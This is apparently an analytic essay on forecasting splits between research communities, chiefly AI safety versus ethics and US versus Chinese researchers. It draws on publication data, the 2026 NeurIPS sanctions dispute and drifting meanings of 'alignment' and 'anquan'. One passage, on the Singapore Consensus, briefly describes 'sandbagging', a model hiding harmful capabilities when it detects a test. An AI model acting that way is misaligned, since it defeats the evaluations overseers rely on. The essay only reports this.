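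Politics may be harder to predict from papers than technology. Klavans and colleagues' method did worst in the group of fields that includes law, political science and economics, where its warnings were right 20% of the time. The researchers suggest popular media and the internet might give better early signals in those fields. A decoupling between the United States and China would depend heavily on governments, so news of proposed visa rules could be more useful than another year of coauthorship data.

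Finally, research communities often divide without a quarrel. Murdick and Klavans describe a community that in 2018 studied how to edit images with generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two neural networks against each other. By 2021 it had divided into communities working on video repair, biometric security, video compression and the model's internal representation of images. If an analyst counted every division as a split, splits would be common and easy to predict, but the forecasts would be useless to anyone worried that researchers no longer exchange results.

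### The karate club

A network can show where a group would split without showing whether it will. The classic example is Wayne Zachary's 1977 study *An Information Flow Model for Conflict and Fission in Small Groups*. Zachary observed a university karate club from 1970 to 1972, while its instructor and its president argued over the price of lessons. The club eventually split, and the instructor's supporters formed a new club.

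Zachary recorded which of 34 members met outside lessons and gave more weight to pairs who met in several settings. He then looked for the *minimum cut*, the set of ties with the smallest total weight whose removal would disconnect the instructor from the president. He predicted that each member would join the leader on their side of the cut, and he was right about 33 of the 34. The exception was a student three weeks from a black belt test, who stayed with the instructor because he would otherwise have lost his rank.

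Zachary's method required knowing that there was a conflict and who led each side. It gave no date for the split, and it couldn't have warned of one, because every connected network has a minimum cut, including the networks of clubs that never divide. Zachary studied one club that did divide, so his result can't be used to estimate how often clubs split or how often the method would raise a false alarm.

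An analyst could use this approach to answer a narrower question about AI safety: if safety and ethics researchers stopped working together, which side would each bridge author stay with? The analyst could publish predictions now and, after a split, compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule that people stay with the side where they have more coauthors.

Newer tools make related predictions on a much larger scale. *PreScience* (2026) is a benchmark for forecasting scientific papers, and one of its tasks is to predict who will collaborate. If a model trained on earlier papers predicted 200 joint safety–ethics papers for a given year and only 120 appeared, collaboration between the two fields would probably have changed. This comparison would help detect a split soon after it began, but it wouldn't forecast one.

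### Critical slowing down

Another idea from outside bibliometrics does concern timing. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed signs that a system such as a lake or a climate is approaching a tipping point. One sign is *critical slowing down*, in which the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it loses resilience.

Applied to research, the disturbance might be a cancelled conference that lowers joint papers for a year. A simple model is

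next year's deviation = a × this year's deviation + random noise

where the deviation is the gap between the measure and its usual level. If a is 0.3, 30% of the gap remains after a year, and if a is 0.6, 60% remains. The variance of the measure is the variance of the noise divided by (1 − a²), so a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 also makes the variance 42% larger. An analyst would watch for both changes while the average level of collaboration still looked normal.

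Annual safety data cover far too few years to detect a change in autocorrelation. Distinguishing a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.3 from one of 0.6 at two standard errors would take about 69 observations before the change and 69 after it, or 138 years of annual data, and ETO's safety labels for OpenAlex papers start in 2010. Monthly data would cut this to eleven and a half years, but 400 joint papers a year is only about 33 a month, and chance would move that number by about 17% in a typical month. Conference deadlines would add a seasonal pattern.

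Pooling years reduces the noise but adds correlation between neighbouring values. If each value is the average of two consecutive years, neighbouring values share a year of data, so even a purely random series has a correlation of 0.5 between one value and the next. An analyst who started pooling partway through the series could mistake the change in method for a loss of resilience.

Slowing down also appears only when a system approaches its tipping point gradually. It might precede a split between safety and ethics researchers if trust declined over several years and collaboration took longer to recover after each dispute. But a sudden government ban on joint projects could separate two communities even if their collaboration had recovered quickly from every earlier disturbance.

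## Did publication data move before past separations?

Some changes in the publication record might warn of a sudden ban, although critical slowing down could not. Three disruptions left enough evidence to check this: the boycott of German and Austrian science after the First World War, the US China Initiative, and the dispute over the NeurIPS conference in March 2026.

### The boycott after the First World War

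The First World War divided European science almost as soon as it began in the summer of 1914. Journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all. In October, 93 German scientists, artists and writers signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct, which embittered many colleagues abroad. The formal boycott began after the war, in 1919, when academies from the Allied countries set up the International Research Council, which shut out scientists from the defeated countries until 1926.

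Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that scientists cited recent research from abroad less often after 1914. The titles of papers from different countries also became less similar, another sign that ideas were not crossing borders.

War harms science in many ways unrelated to lost contact, such as sending young researchers to the front. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but losing foreign journals and meetings should have hurt those who relied on foreign research more.

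Publication data did move before past separations. Scientists who had depended on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. An analyst watching for a split today should therefore separately track citations to the most influential recent papers, because an average over all papers could hide the most damaging losses.

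If the event to forecast is the formal boycott of 1919, the fall in citations came up to five years earlier. But the war caused both the fall and the boycott, and the war was already public knowledge. Nobody could have tracked citations at the time anyway, since the first large citation index for science appeared only in the 1960s.

The case does support counting recent references separately, since the fall that Iaria and colleagues found was in citations of recent foreign work.

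### How long a halt takes to reach the data

Joint papers also lag behind changes in collaboration, because a paper published this year usually reports work that began earlier. Suppose researchers in two countries start 100 joint projects a year, and 20% lead to a paper in the same year, 50% in the next year and 30% in the year after that. Then suppose the number of new projects halves at the start of 2027.

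| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New joint projects | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Joint papers published | 100 | 90 | 65 | 50 |
| Data nearly complete | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |

*These figures are invented and assume that databases need a year to catch up.*

The fall from 100 to 90 papers is too small to distinguish from chance, since either count could easily vary by about 10. The fall to 65 is convincing, at about 2.7 standard errors, but the analyst sees it only in early 2030. Half of the new collaboration would have disappeared three years before the analyst could see this clearly in the data.

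Computer science conferences publish faster than many journals, so the delay for AI safety may be shorter, but some delay will remain as long as the measure counts finished work.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department announced the China Initiative in November 2018 and ended it in February 2022. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began investigating scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. Researchers have since studied the effects on scientists in the US and China who already worked with colleagues in the other country.

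*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, scientists with Chinese coauthors became less productive than scientists with coauthors in other foreign countries, especially when papers were weighted by impact. The decline was steeper in fields that had received more NIH money and worked more with China.

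*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compared researchers in China who had worked with US coauthors with those who had worked with European ones. After the China Initiative began, the first group turned away from US coauthors. The average quality of their papers and coauthors also fell, with the largest declines among the most productive researchers and those in fields that Americans dominated.

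Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether American scientists changed their research topics to protect themselves, in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. They selected US-based scientists and engineers who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, had kept publishing, and had led at least one grant. After matching on earlier characteristics, they compared 6,926 of these researchers with 13,685 who had worked with other foreign countries but not with China.

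From 2019 the two groups diverged:

- Scientists with Chinese coauthors received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than the comparison group. The fall in funding from all sources was 10.8%, which is less certain (p = 0.059).
- They moved further from their usual topics, which Li and colleagues measured by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those cited in the scientist's earlier work.
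- By the end of 2021, 92% were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group. That gap amounts to about 200 people.

The scientists had started to change topics before they received any new grant, so new funding alone does not explain the change. Switching seems to have helped some of them. Among scientists who switched, those with Chinese coauthors received about as much federal funding as the comparison group. In the fields with the highest dropout rates, which included particle physics, nanotechnology and digital hardware, switching was associated with even larger funding losses.

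Part of the gap may be due to the pandemic rather than American policy. China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, which would have hurt scientists with partners in China more than those with partners elsewhere. But the change in topics began in 2019, before the pandemic.

The equal dropout rates before 2019 are also less reassuring than they look. Li and colleagues included only people with at least three papers from 2014 to 2018, so few in either group could have dropped out early.

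The record would not have warned anyone of the Initiative. Funding and topics changed in the year after the announcement, and an analyst would have needed even longer to see the change. The dropout measure is slower still, because it counts people as dropouts only after three consecutive years without a paper. Someone whose last paper appeared in 2018 could not count as a dropout until the end of 2021, shortly before the Initiative ended.

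The changes in topic probably could not have given much advance warning of the later fall in joint papers. ASPI found that joint US–China technology research peaked in 2019, the same year scientists began to switch topics.

Topic changes can also look like lost collaborations in data from a single field. Suppose an American robustness researcher with coauthors in Beijing moves into medical imaging. The group's new papers fall outside the safety corpus, so the number of joint safety papers drops even if the researcher still writes with the same coauthors. Following a fixed group of people across all their papers would show whether they had stopped collaborating or only changed topics.

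### The NeurIPS dispute, day by day

On 23 March 2026 the US-based NeurIPS Foundation released a handbook for conference authors. Caixin reported in *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) that the foundation wrote it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations.

Within days, the China Computer Federation, a professional body, called for a boycott, and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) condemned the rule on 26 March. Objections also came from outside China. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review any papers for the conference.

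On 27 March the organisers apologised and changed the rule. They wrote on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page that the handbook had linked to a US government sanctions tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and they blamed a miscommunication with the foundation's lawyers.

CAST did not reverse its own decision. Yicai Global (2026) reported that CAST had stopped taking applications for funding to travel to NeurIPS and would not accept papers from the 2026 conference as "representative works" when scholars applied for CAST's own projects. This is narrower than refusing to recognise the papers at all, because a university could still count them towards a promotion.

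The dates of the conference, most of them from NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, show how slowly papers could register any of this.

| Date | Event | Days after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2026 | Handbook with the sanctions rule | 0 |
| 26 March | CAST condemns the rule | 3 |
| 27 March | CAST cuts travel money; NeurIPS reverses the rule | 4 |
| 6 May | Full papers due | 44 |
| 24 September | Authors learn whether their papers are in | 185 |
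| 6 December | Conference opens in Sydney | 258 |
| 2027 | Papers reach the main databases | Roughly a year or more |

Even this timetable is too optimistic. Most teams that submitted in May had probably formed before March, so the 2026 papers can show who withdrew but not which partnerships never began. The absence of those partnerships might first be visible in the papers accepted for the 2027 conference.

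Anyone coding the event for a dataset would also have to decide how many institutions the rule affected, and could get the number badly wrong by relying on one news story. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) names a Treasury list with about 873 Chinese entities. But the handbook linked to a search tool that covers several lists, and The Wire China reported that the organisers had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

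### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the NeurIPS 2026 papers by country yet. Accounts from spring are mixed. A researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he could not decide whether to submit, partly because his coauthors elsewhere had different priorities. A scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years said that many peers would not submit because they feared Chinese institutions would consider it "politically incorrect".

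Earlier conferences give a baseline. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 author entries for China and 9,058 for the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from the top 50 institutions at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, in April 2026. NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) attributes 2,446 (39%) of the 6,341 papers at ICML in July to first authors from Chinese institutions and 1,675 (26%) to first authors from American ones.

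ICLR and ICML took place after the dispute, but their submission deadlines had passed by the end of January. They therefore show the level before the dispute and can't show how Chinese researchers responded to it.

The three figures also measure different things: all authors, contributions from the largest institutions, and first authors. AI World, a tracker of AI research, also changed its method between conferences. For NeurIPS 2025, it used affiliations from authors' registrations on OpenReview, the platform that handles paper submissions and reviews, but it used a more direct source for ICLR 2026. If it uses the newer method for NeurIPS 2026, part of any difference from 2025 will come from the change in method.

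A consistent count could detect a fairly small boycott. If 39% of first authors at a conference of about 5,300 papers were based in China, a fall of two percentage points the next year would be about two standard errors. A count of joint US–China papers is far less sensitive, since it would have to fall by more than a fifth for the change to be as detectable.

The analyst would still need a comparison group, as in the studies of the China Initiative. China's share of papers at these conferences has been rising, so a boycott might only slow the rise. If China's share rose by five points in a year at ICML but stayed level at NeurIPS, the best estimate would be that the boycott lowered its NeurIPS share by five points. The number of Chinese papers would be a poor measure of the effect, because submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025.

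Submissions to IJCAI, a general AI conference in Bremen in August 2026, hint at how Chinese authors respond to official disapproval. The China Computer Federation had downgraded the conference from its top category to its second, and Chinese universities use these categories in promotions. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and concludes that the rankings matter less than people thought. That conclusion is premature because the article does not date the downgrade, and authors could not have reacted if it came after the submission deadline.

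The NeurIPS organisers have kept their ties with China. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Liu is the first person to give an invited talk at the main venue while employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute. One invitation is weak evidence about thousands of authors, but it is hard to reconcile with a conference closing itself to China.

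### Signs that come before papers

In three past separations, tracking institutions would have revealed the disruption earlier than tracking papers. In March 2026, a rule changed first, and travel funding stopped within four days. Researchers then had about six weeks to decide whether to submit. The China Initiative followed a similar order, with a policy introduced in late 2018 and funding and topics changing from 2019. In 1914, researchers lost access to journals and travel before citations fell, though the formal ban came last.

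These cases can't show how often a new rule leads to a split, because each is known for the disruption it caused. Institutional signs can also raise false alarms. The NeurIPS rule lasted four days. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, such as Iran and Cuba.

An analyst could avoid false alarms by waiting to see whether a rule lasts. With a 90-day wait, the original NeurIPS rule would not have triggered a warning. Had the rule stayed in force, the warning would have come on 21 June, three months before authors heard whether their papers were accepted.

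Several of these signs would be cheap to track:

- **Eligibility rules.** An analyst could save every version of the handbooks of the main conferences. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook is already at its third version, and its section on eligibility now only refers readers to guidelines from the US State Department. Someone who read that version alone would find no trace of the dispute.
- **Travel money and recognition.** Bodies such as CAST announce which conferences they will pay for and which papers they will count. These decisions affect researchers' careers directly, and they can outlast the dispute that caused them.
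- **Submissions by country.** Conference organisers know who has submitted months before anyone else does. The IJCAI organisers presented their figures at the closing ceremony. If NeurIPS published its own soon after the May deadline, outsiders would gain more than four months.
- **Attendance.** China had the most registrations at IJCAI, 669, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers in the halls. An organiser of the conference blamed visa refusals at the German consulate in Guangzhou. A count of papers would miss this entirely, because the absent authors' papers were still accepted. Comparing registrations with the badges people collect would reveal it.
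- **Grants.** Public records of awards would show whether scientists with foreign coauthors had begun to lose funding, as they did in the United States from 2019.

Some papers are also visible sooner, because NeurIPS lets authors post preprints in its format during review. Counting these preprints by country each May and June would give a rough early estimate. The count would miss authors who wait for a decision, who might well include Chinese teams worried about being seen to submit.

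The list suits a division between countries, where governments and national bodies issue rules. Governments are unlikely to forbid safety researchers from working with ethics researchers, so an analyst studying that division might instead track funding calls that exclude one side's topics, or conferences that set up separate tracks. For a division between companies and universities, the closest equivalent is probably the terms on which companies give outsiders access to their models.

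### Could a slow decline invite a ban?

Restrictions may seem to come before the decline in collaboration only because analysts start measuring too late. Gallo and colleagues found that US–China collaboration in AI had been falling relative to its expected level since about 2000, eighteen years before the China Initiative. On this view, weak ties made the restrictions possible. When few researchers have partners in the other country, few will lose from a ban or spend time fighting it, and officials hear from fewer people who can vouch for scientists on the other side.

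NeurIPS reversed the rule after four days, which fits this argument. China supplied more authors than any other country in 2025, so a boycott would have removed a large part of the conference programme. Researchers in countries with fewer authors have less leverage. After the reversal, the handbook discussed in The Transmitter still required the foundation to comply with US sanctions. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, suggested that the organisers could at least state whether they had asked for exemptions. The reversal is only one episode, though, and the organisers' explanation is that they had made a mistake.

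The First World War is weaker evidence that publication data moves before a separation. References to recent foreign work fell years before the formal boycott, but scientists had cited one another freely until the war began, and the war explains both the drop in references and the boycott.

Slow declines in collaboration are common and bans are rare, which makes forecasting difficult. In Gallo and colleagues' data, collaboration declined relative to chance between most pairs of leading AI countries, including France and Germany, neither of which has restricted research with the other. An analyst who treated every such decline as a warning would have been right about the United States and China, though nearly two decades early, and wrong about many other pairs.

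The argument is still worth testing, because if it is right, publication data could show where a barrier would meet the least resistance. An analyst could collect formal restrictions on research between pairs of countries over several decades and match each pair with a similar pair that had none. If collaboration had usually been falling faster in the restricted pairs during the five years before the restriction, the decline would give some warning. If collaboration had followed similar trends in both groups until then, watching the rule-makers would be more useful than tracking publications.

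## What a split would do to shared safety concepts

Researchers who have stopped working together can keep using the same terms for years. Counts of joint papers and citations don't show whether those terms still mean the same thing to each group, and the researchers may not know either.

### How a word comes apart

Groups that work closely together develop their own shorthand. *Team talk* reports an experiment on communication networks in which teams drifted from everyday speech into jargon as they became more efficient. This drift was less likely when one member handled most of the communication.

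Outsiders notice new jargon because they don't recognise it, but they are more likely to miss a new meaning for a familiar word. Suppose two groups agree that a chatbot should be "robust". One tests this by attacking the chatbot, and the other by talking to it in regional dialects. Newcomers learn the word from their own group's tests. After a few years, a researcher in one group could accept the other group's claim that a model is robust but misunderstand what that group found.

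### Alignment as control and alignment as justice

"Alignment" already has several meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces the earliest uses, from 2014 onwards, to work on managing highly advanced future AI systems. Other authors have since proposed variants such as "collective", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment. The paper argues that this variety hides disagreements about values behind definitions that sound technical.

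Roytburg and Miller, who measured the gap between safety and ethics researchers, say the main difference is that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Suppose a company tells a hiring system to prefer applicants without career breaks, and the system does so. If alignment means control, the system is aligned because it does what the company intended. If it means justice, the system is misaligned because it serves the employer at the expense of people who took time off to raise children. So two researchers could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

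The two communities also look for different evidence. Silva examined 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers study people, and 0.4% audit a system. A student who learns the word "alignment" from safety papers will mostly see it next to benchmark scores, though Silva's figures don't measure what anyone means by the word.

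Safety researchers also use the word "alignment" loosely. Many definitions refer to what a user or developer intended, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. The paper recommends specifying the target before assessing a system. In the hiring example, each researcher would then have to write down whose aims count, which would make the disagreement visible. Because the word is used loosely, finding two meanings is not enough to show a growing split, and an analyst would have to show that the meanings have moved further apart.

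### Safety, security and *anquan*

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by where the danger comes from. In Zhao's (2026) simple version, from *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), safety means a system doesn't harm its surroundings, and security means threats in the surroundings don't harm the system. Chinese computer scientists have long used one word, *anquan*, for both.

Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the checks on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road. The attack is a security threat, but it defeats the safety argument. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask how the makers would stop an attacker. Zhao proposes that new papers and textbooks keep *anquan* for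 safety and use *anbao* for security. Zhao concedes that the older usage is fixed in Chinese laws and standards, and would not change those names.

English has separate words for safety and security, but *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) finds that English-speaking researchers and policymakers often use the terms interchangeably or inconsistently. It notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counted protection against malicious use as part of safety.

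Researchers also use "safety" more narrowly than they define it. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they would probably accept that the field includes any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, but in practice they often treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) disputes the idea that safety research is mainly about threats to human survival, because its survey of the research found a much broader range of motives. Both papers can be right if safety researchers study many everyday problems but leave out those that ethics researchers regard as theirs.

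Governments have meanwhile been changing the names of their institutions. China Focus and Zhao give the dates:

| Earlier name | New name | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

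The China Focus essay argues that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability, while "security" implies an advantage over rivals. That reading fits the table poorly, since only the British institute adopted "security" and the other two chose words about standards and measurement. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) acknowledges that a renaming may change only the name, but raises the concern that the British change reflects a narrower view of AI risk. A list of the tests each institute ran before and after its renaming would be better evidence than the name.

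China launched a counterpart to these institutes in February 2025, with *anquan* in its Chinese name. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the American and British institutes, doesn't appear set up to test models. They write that Chinese regulators' early priority was "content security", which meant keeping AI systems from producing material that would undermine the Communist Party's control of information. China Media Project argues that parts of this official view are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. But Singer and colleagues found that by 2023 the Chinese discussion had widened to include catastrophic risks from future systems. In this case, the American and Chinese uses of "safety" moved closer together while relations between the governments were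 poor.

### Measuring the cost of reading another community

Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, developed a way to measure how far two fields' vocabularies have diverged. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) explains it with codebooks. Each community gives short codes to the words it uses often and long codes to the words it uses rarely. A writer's text is cheap to encode with the writer's own codebook and more expensive with another community's:

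efficiency = H ÷ Q

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Q = −Σ p log₂ q

Here p is how often the writer's community uses each word, and q is how often the reader's community does. H is the average code length with the writer's codebook, and Q is the average with the reader's. Efficiency is 1 if p and q are the same for every word, and it falls as the communities' vocabularies diverge.

To study one term, an analyst can count only the words that appear near it. In this invented example, four words appear near "alignment":

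| Word | Frequency in safety papers | Frequency in ethics papers | Safety code | Ethics code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| oversight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| fairness | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| community | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

With the safety codebook, words from safety papers take an average of 1.75 bits to encode (½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3). With the ethics codebook, the same words take 2.625 bits. Efficiency is 1.75 ÷ 2.625, or 0.67. If it had been 0.90 five years earlier, the drop would mean that the contexts in which the two communities use "alignment" had become less similar. In real data, the analyst must give every word a small minimum frequency, because a word that one community never uses would otherwise have an infinitely long code.

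Vilhena and colleagues applied the method to phrases in papers from JSTOR, a digital library of journals. They found that jargon divides the ecological sciences into separate groups, while the social sciences are relatively integrated. Efficiency fell as fields became more distant in the citation network, but at a different rate in each field, so citation counts are a poor substitute for measuring vocabulary directly.

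A second method compares a word's *nearest neighbours*, the words that appear in the most similar contexts. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "alignment" are control, oversight, intent, deception and reward in safety papers, and values, justice, participation, oversight and fairness in ethics papers. The lists share only "oversight". As with benchmark overlap, this result can be compared with the overlap between random halves of each community's papers. If two halves of the safety papers share four neighbours and two halves of the ethics papers share three, an overlap of one is unusually low. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) proposes this approach and warns that it only finds candidate words, so someone still has to read the sentences that contain them.

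A program can also separate the senses of a word before counting them. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) did this in *Words as Gatekeepers* for 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. A language model suggested five substitutes for each use of a common word, and substitutes that tended to appear together formed one sense. "Bias", for instance, had separate senses in statistics, electronics, psychology and climate science. This method found more of the specialised meanings listed in an online dictionary than simple word counts did.

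Lucy and colleagues also found that papers with more jargon nearly always had less impact outside their own field. Jargon may not be the cause, since a paper on a narrow topic may both need more jargon and interest fewer outsiders.

### False drift

Small samples can make a word's meaning appear to change when it hasn't. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes a check in which researchers drew 30 random samples of text, all from 1999. The measures still showed change, even though no word could have changed its meaning between samples. The error is larger for rare words. If a Chinese corpus contains "corrigibility" 20 times and an American one contains it 2,000 times, much of the apparent difference in meaning could be noise. *A Wind of Change* (2019) reduced a similar distortion by sampling every word about equally often in both corpora.

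Papers from another field can have the same effect. "Alignment" usually means matching signals in computer communications and matching words or sentences in translation research, according to *Quantification and Analysis of Scientific Language Variation Across Research Fields* (2018). If an analyst added a translation conference to the corpus in 2025, the neighbours of "alignment" would shift towards "sentence" and "bilingual" even if no safety researcher had changed how they used the word.

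Translators can also create false drift. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives a Chinese white paper the English title "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper". A passage on "security issues and ethical implications" begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are about robots not harming people, so "safety" would have fitted at least as well. If translators chose "security" in 2019 and "safety" in 2026, a collection of English translations would make it look as if Chinese authors had changed their priorities, even if they had written *anquan* throughout. Comparing the original Chinese texts avoids this error.

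Renaming an institute creates a similar problem, because its staff will write "security" more often even if they run the same tests. An analyst can compare the same authors' papers from before and after the renaming to see whether the methods sections changed too. If only the introductions changed, the new name probably explains the new wording.

### What joint documents have in common

American and Chinese researchers still write about safety together. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus included staff from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as from American companies. Some of its concepts are specific enough to test. For example, it recommends research on "sandbagging", in which a model hides its harmful capabilities when it detects a test. A companion report on AI agents, which act with little supervision, sets out ten principles, including "least privilege", a computer security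 rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its task.

The document's glossary is more cautious. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as making an AI system meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and define control separately as monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary. They note that other authors use "non-equivalent definitions" and that their own apply only to this document. The glossary has no entry for "safety" or "security". The contributors also took part as individuals, and the document excluded policy research, so they did not have to agree on how a government should respond to a model that sandbags.

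Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations guided the International AI Safety Report 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the expert panel gave only technical feedback, the chair has final responsibility, and the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government.

Better evidence comes from people who use the report's concepts afterwards. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes organising talks between the two governments around the report's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

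But Xiao describes the first category, malicious use, as misuse by "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The report's category is broader, and its evidence on cyberattacks includes groups linked to governments. Xiao may have narrowed it on purpose, since neither government is likely to want to negotiate over its own hackers. Even so, two delegations could agree to discuss "malicious use" but prepare to talk about different attackers.

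### Agreement, or wording that each side can accept?

The most detailed comparison of official language is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They read 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in the original languages and graded how far the two countries' positions overlapped.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
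|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

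The countries agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. The two governance methods with strong overlap also demand little of anyone. Few governments would object to consulting interested groups, whereas a liability rule decides who pays. One would expect this pattern if some of the agreement were only in the wording, but governments could also understand a risk in the same way and choose different laws because their legal systems differ.

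American and Chinese documents both mention hazardous chemicals, for example, but they use different tests for the risk. The 2023 American executive order on AI focused on how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. The Chinese think tank CAICT filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", next to gambling and pornography, and tested whether a model produces forbidden text. CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines", which is closer to the language of international safety statements, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that the evaluation still focused on content.

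The comparison is also becoming dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages they coded, 161 (85%) came from the executive branch. Many of those came from the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so some of the overlap is with a policy that no longer exists. The researchers didn't calculate how consistently different readers coded the passages, although two of them graded each case of overlap independently and then settled their disagreements.

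A more direct test would give American and Chinese researchers the same 100 descriptions of AI incidents and ask which are safety failures. Suppose each group says yes to 80 and they give the same answer on 80. That sounds like strong agreement, but two groups that each said yes at random 80% of the time would match on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The agreement beyond chance is

(80% − 68%) ÷ (100% − 68%) = 0.38

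where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If researchers within each country scored 0.75 with one another, the two countries would be using the word differently. The cases on which they disagreed would also show where the meanings part. The parallel glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks could help with choosing the cases, because it already marks some of the differences.

### Where a split does harm

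Separate communities may repeat each other's work without knowing it. Some repetition is useful, since a result that two independent groups reach is more reliable. But a group that can't find the other's negative results will spend time and money on methods that have already failed.

Tests that measure different things are a bigger problem, because more data doesn't make them comparable. Suppose a model refuses 98% of questions on a list of forbidden chemicals. In a separate trial, novices who use the model complete 30% of laboratory tasks, while those who use only a search engine complete 20%. The first result would satisfy a regulator concerned with forbidden text, but the second could worry one concerned with weapons. A country that has run only one of these tests can't tell from the result whether the model would pass the other.

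Rules can be incompatible in the same way. In the documents Siddiqui and colleagues read, American requirements for adversarial testing focused on powerful general models with possible military uses, while Chinese ones covered all kinds of AI. A company selling the same product in both countries could need two sets of tests, and neither regulator could rely on the other's results.

Confusion could be most dangerous during an emergency. Xiao warns that a government could mistake a technical failure in an AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If a Chinese agency reported an "*anquan* incident" without details, an American official might not know whether a system had malfunctioned or somebody had broken into it, because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Xiao proposes emergency contact points between the two governments, and a short form with separate fields for the cause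 and the harm would make them more useful.

### Why some separation can help

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue a less promising method. Suppose 100 researchers would have a 60% chance of success if they all worked on method A. Suppose also that if 30 of them moved to method B, A's chance would fall only to 55% and B would have a 30% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one method works would then be about 69% (1 − 0.45 × 0.70).

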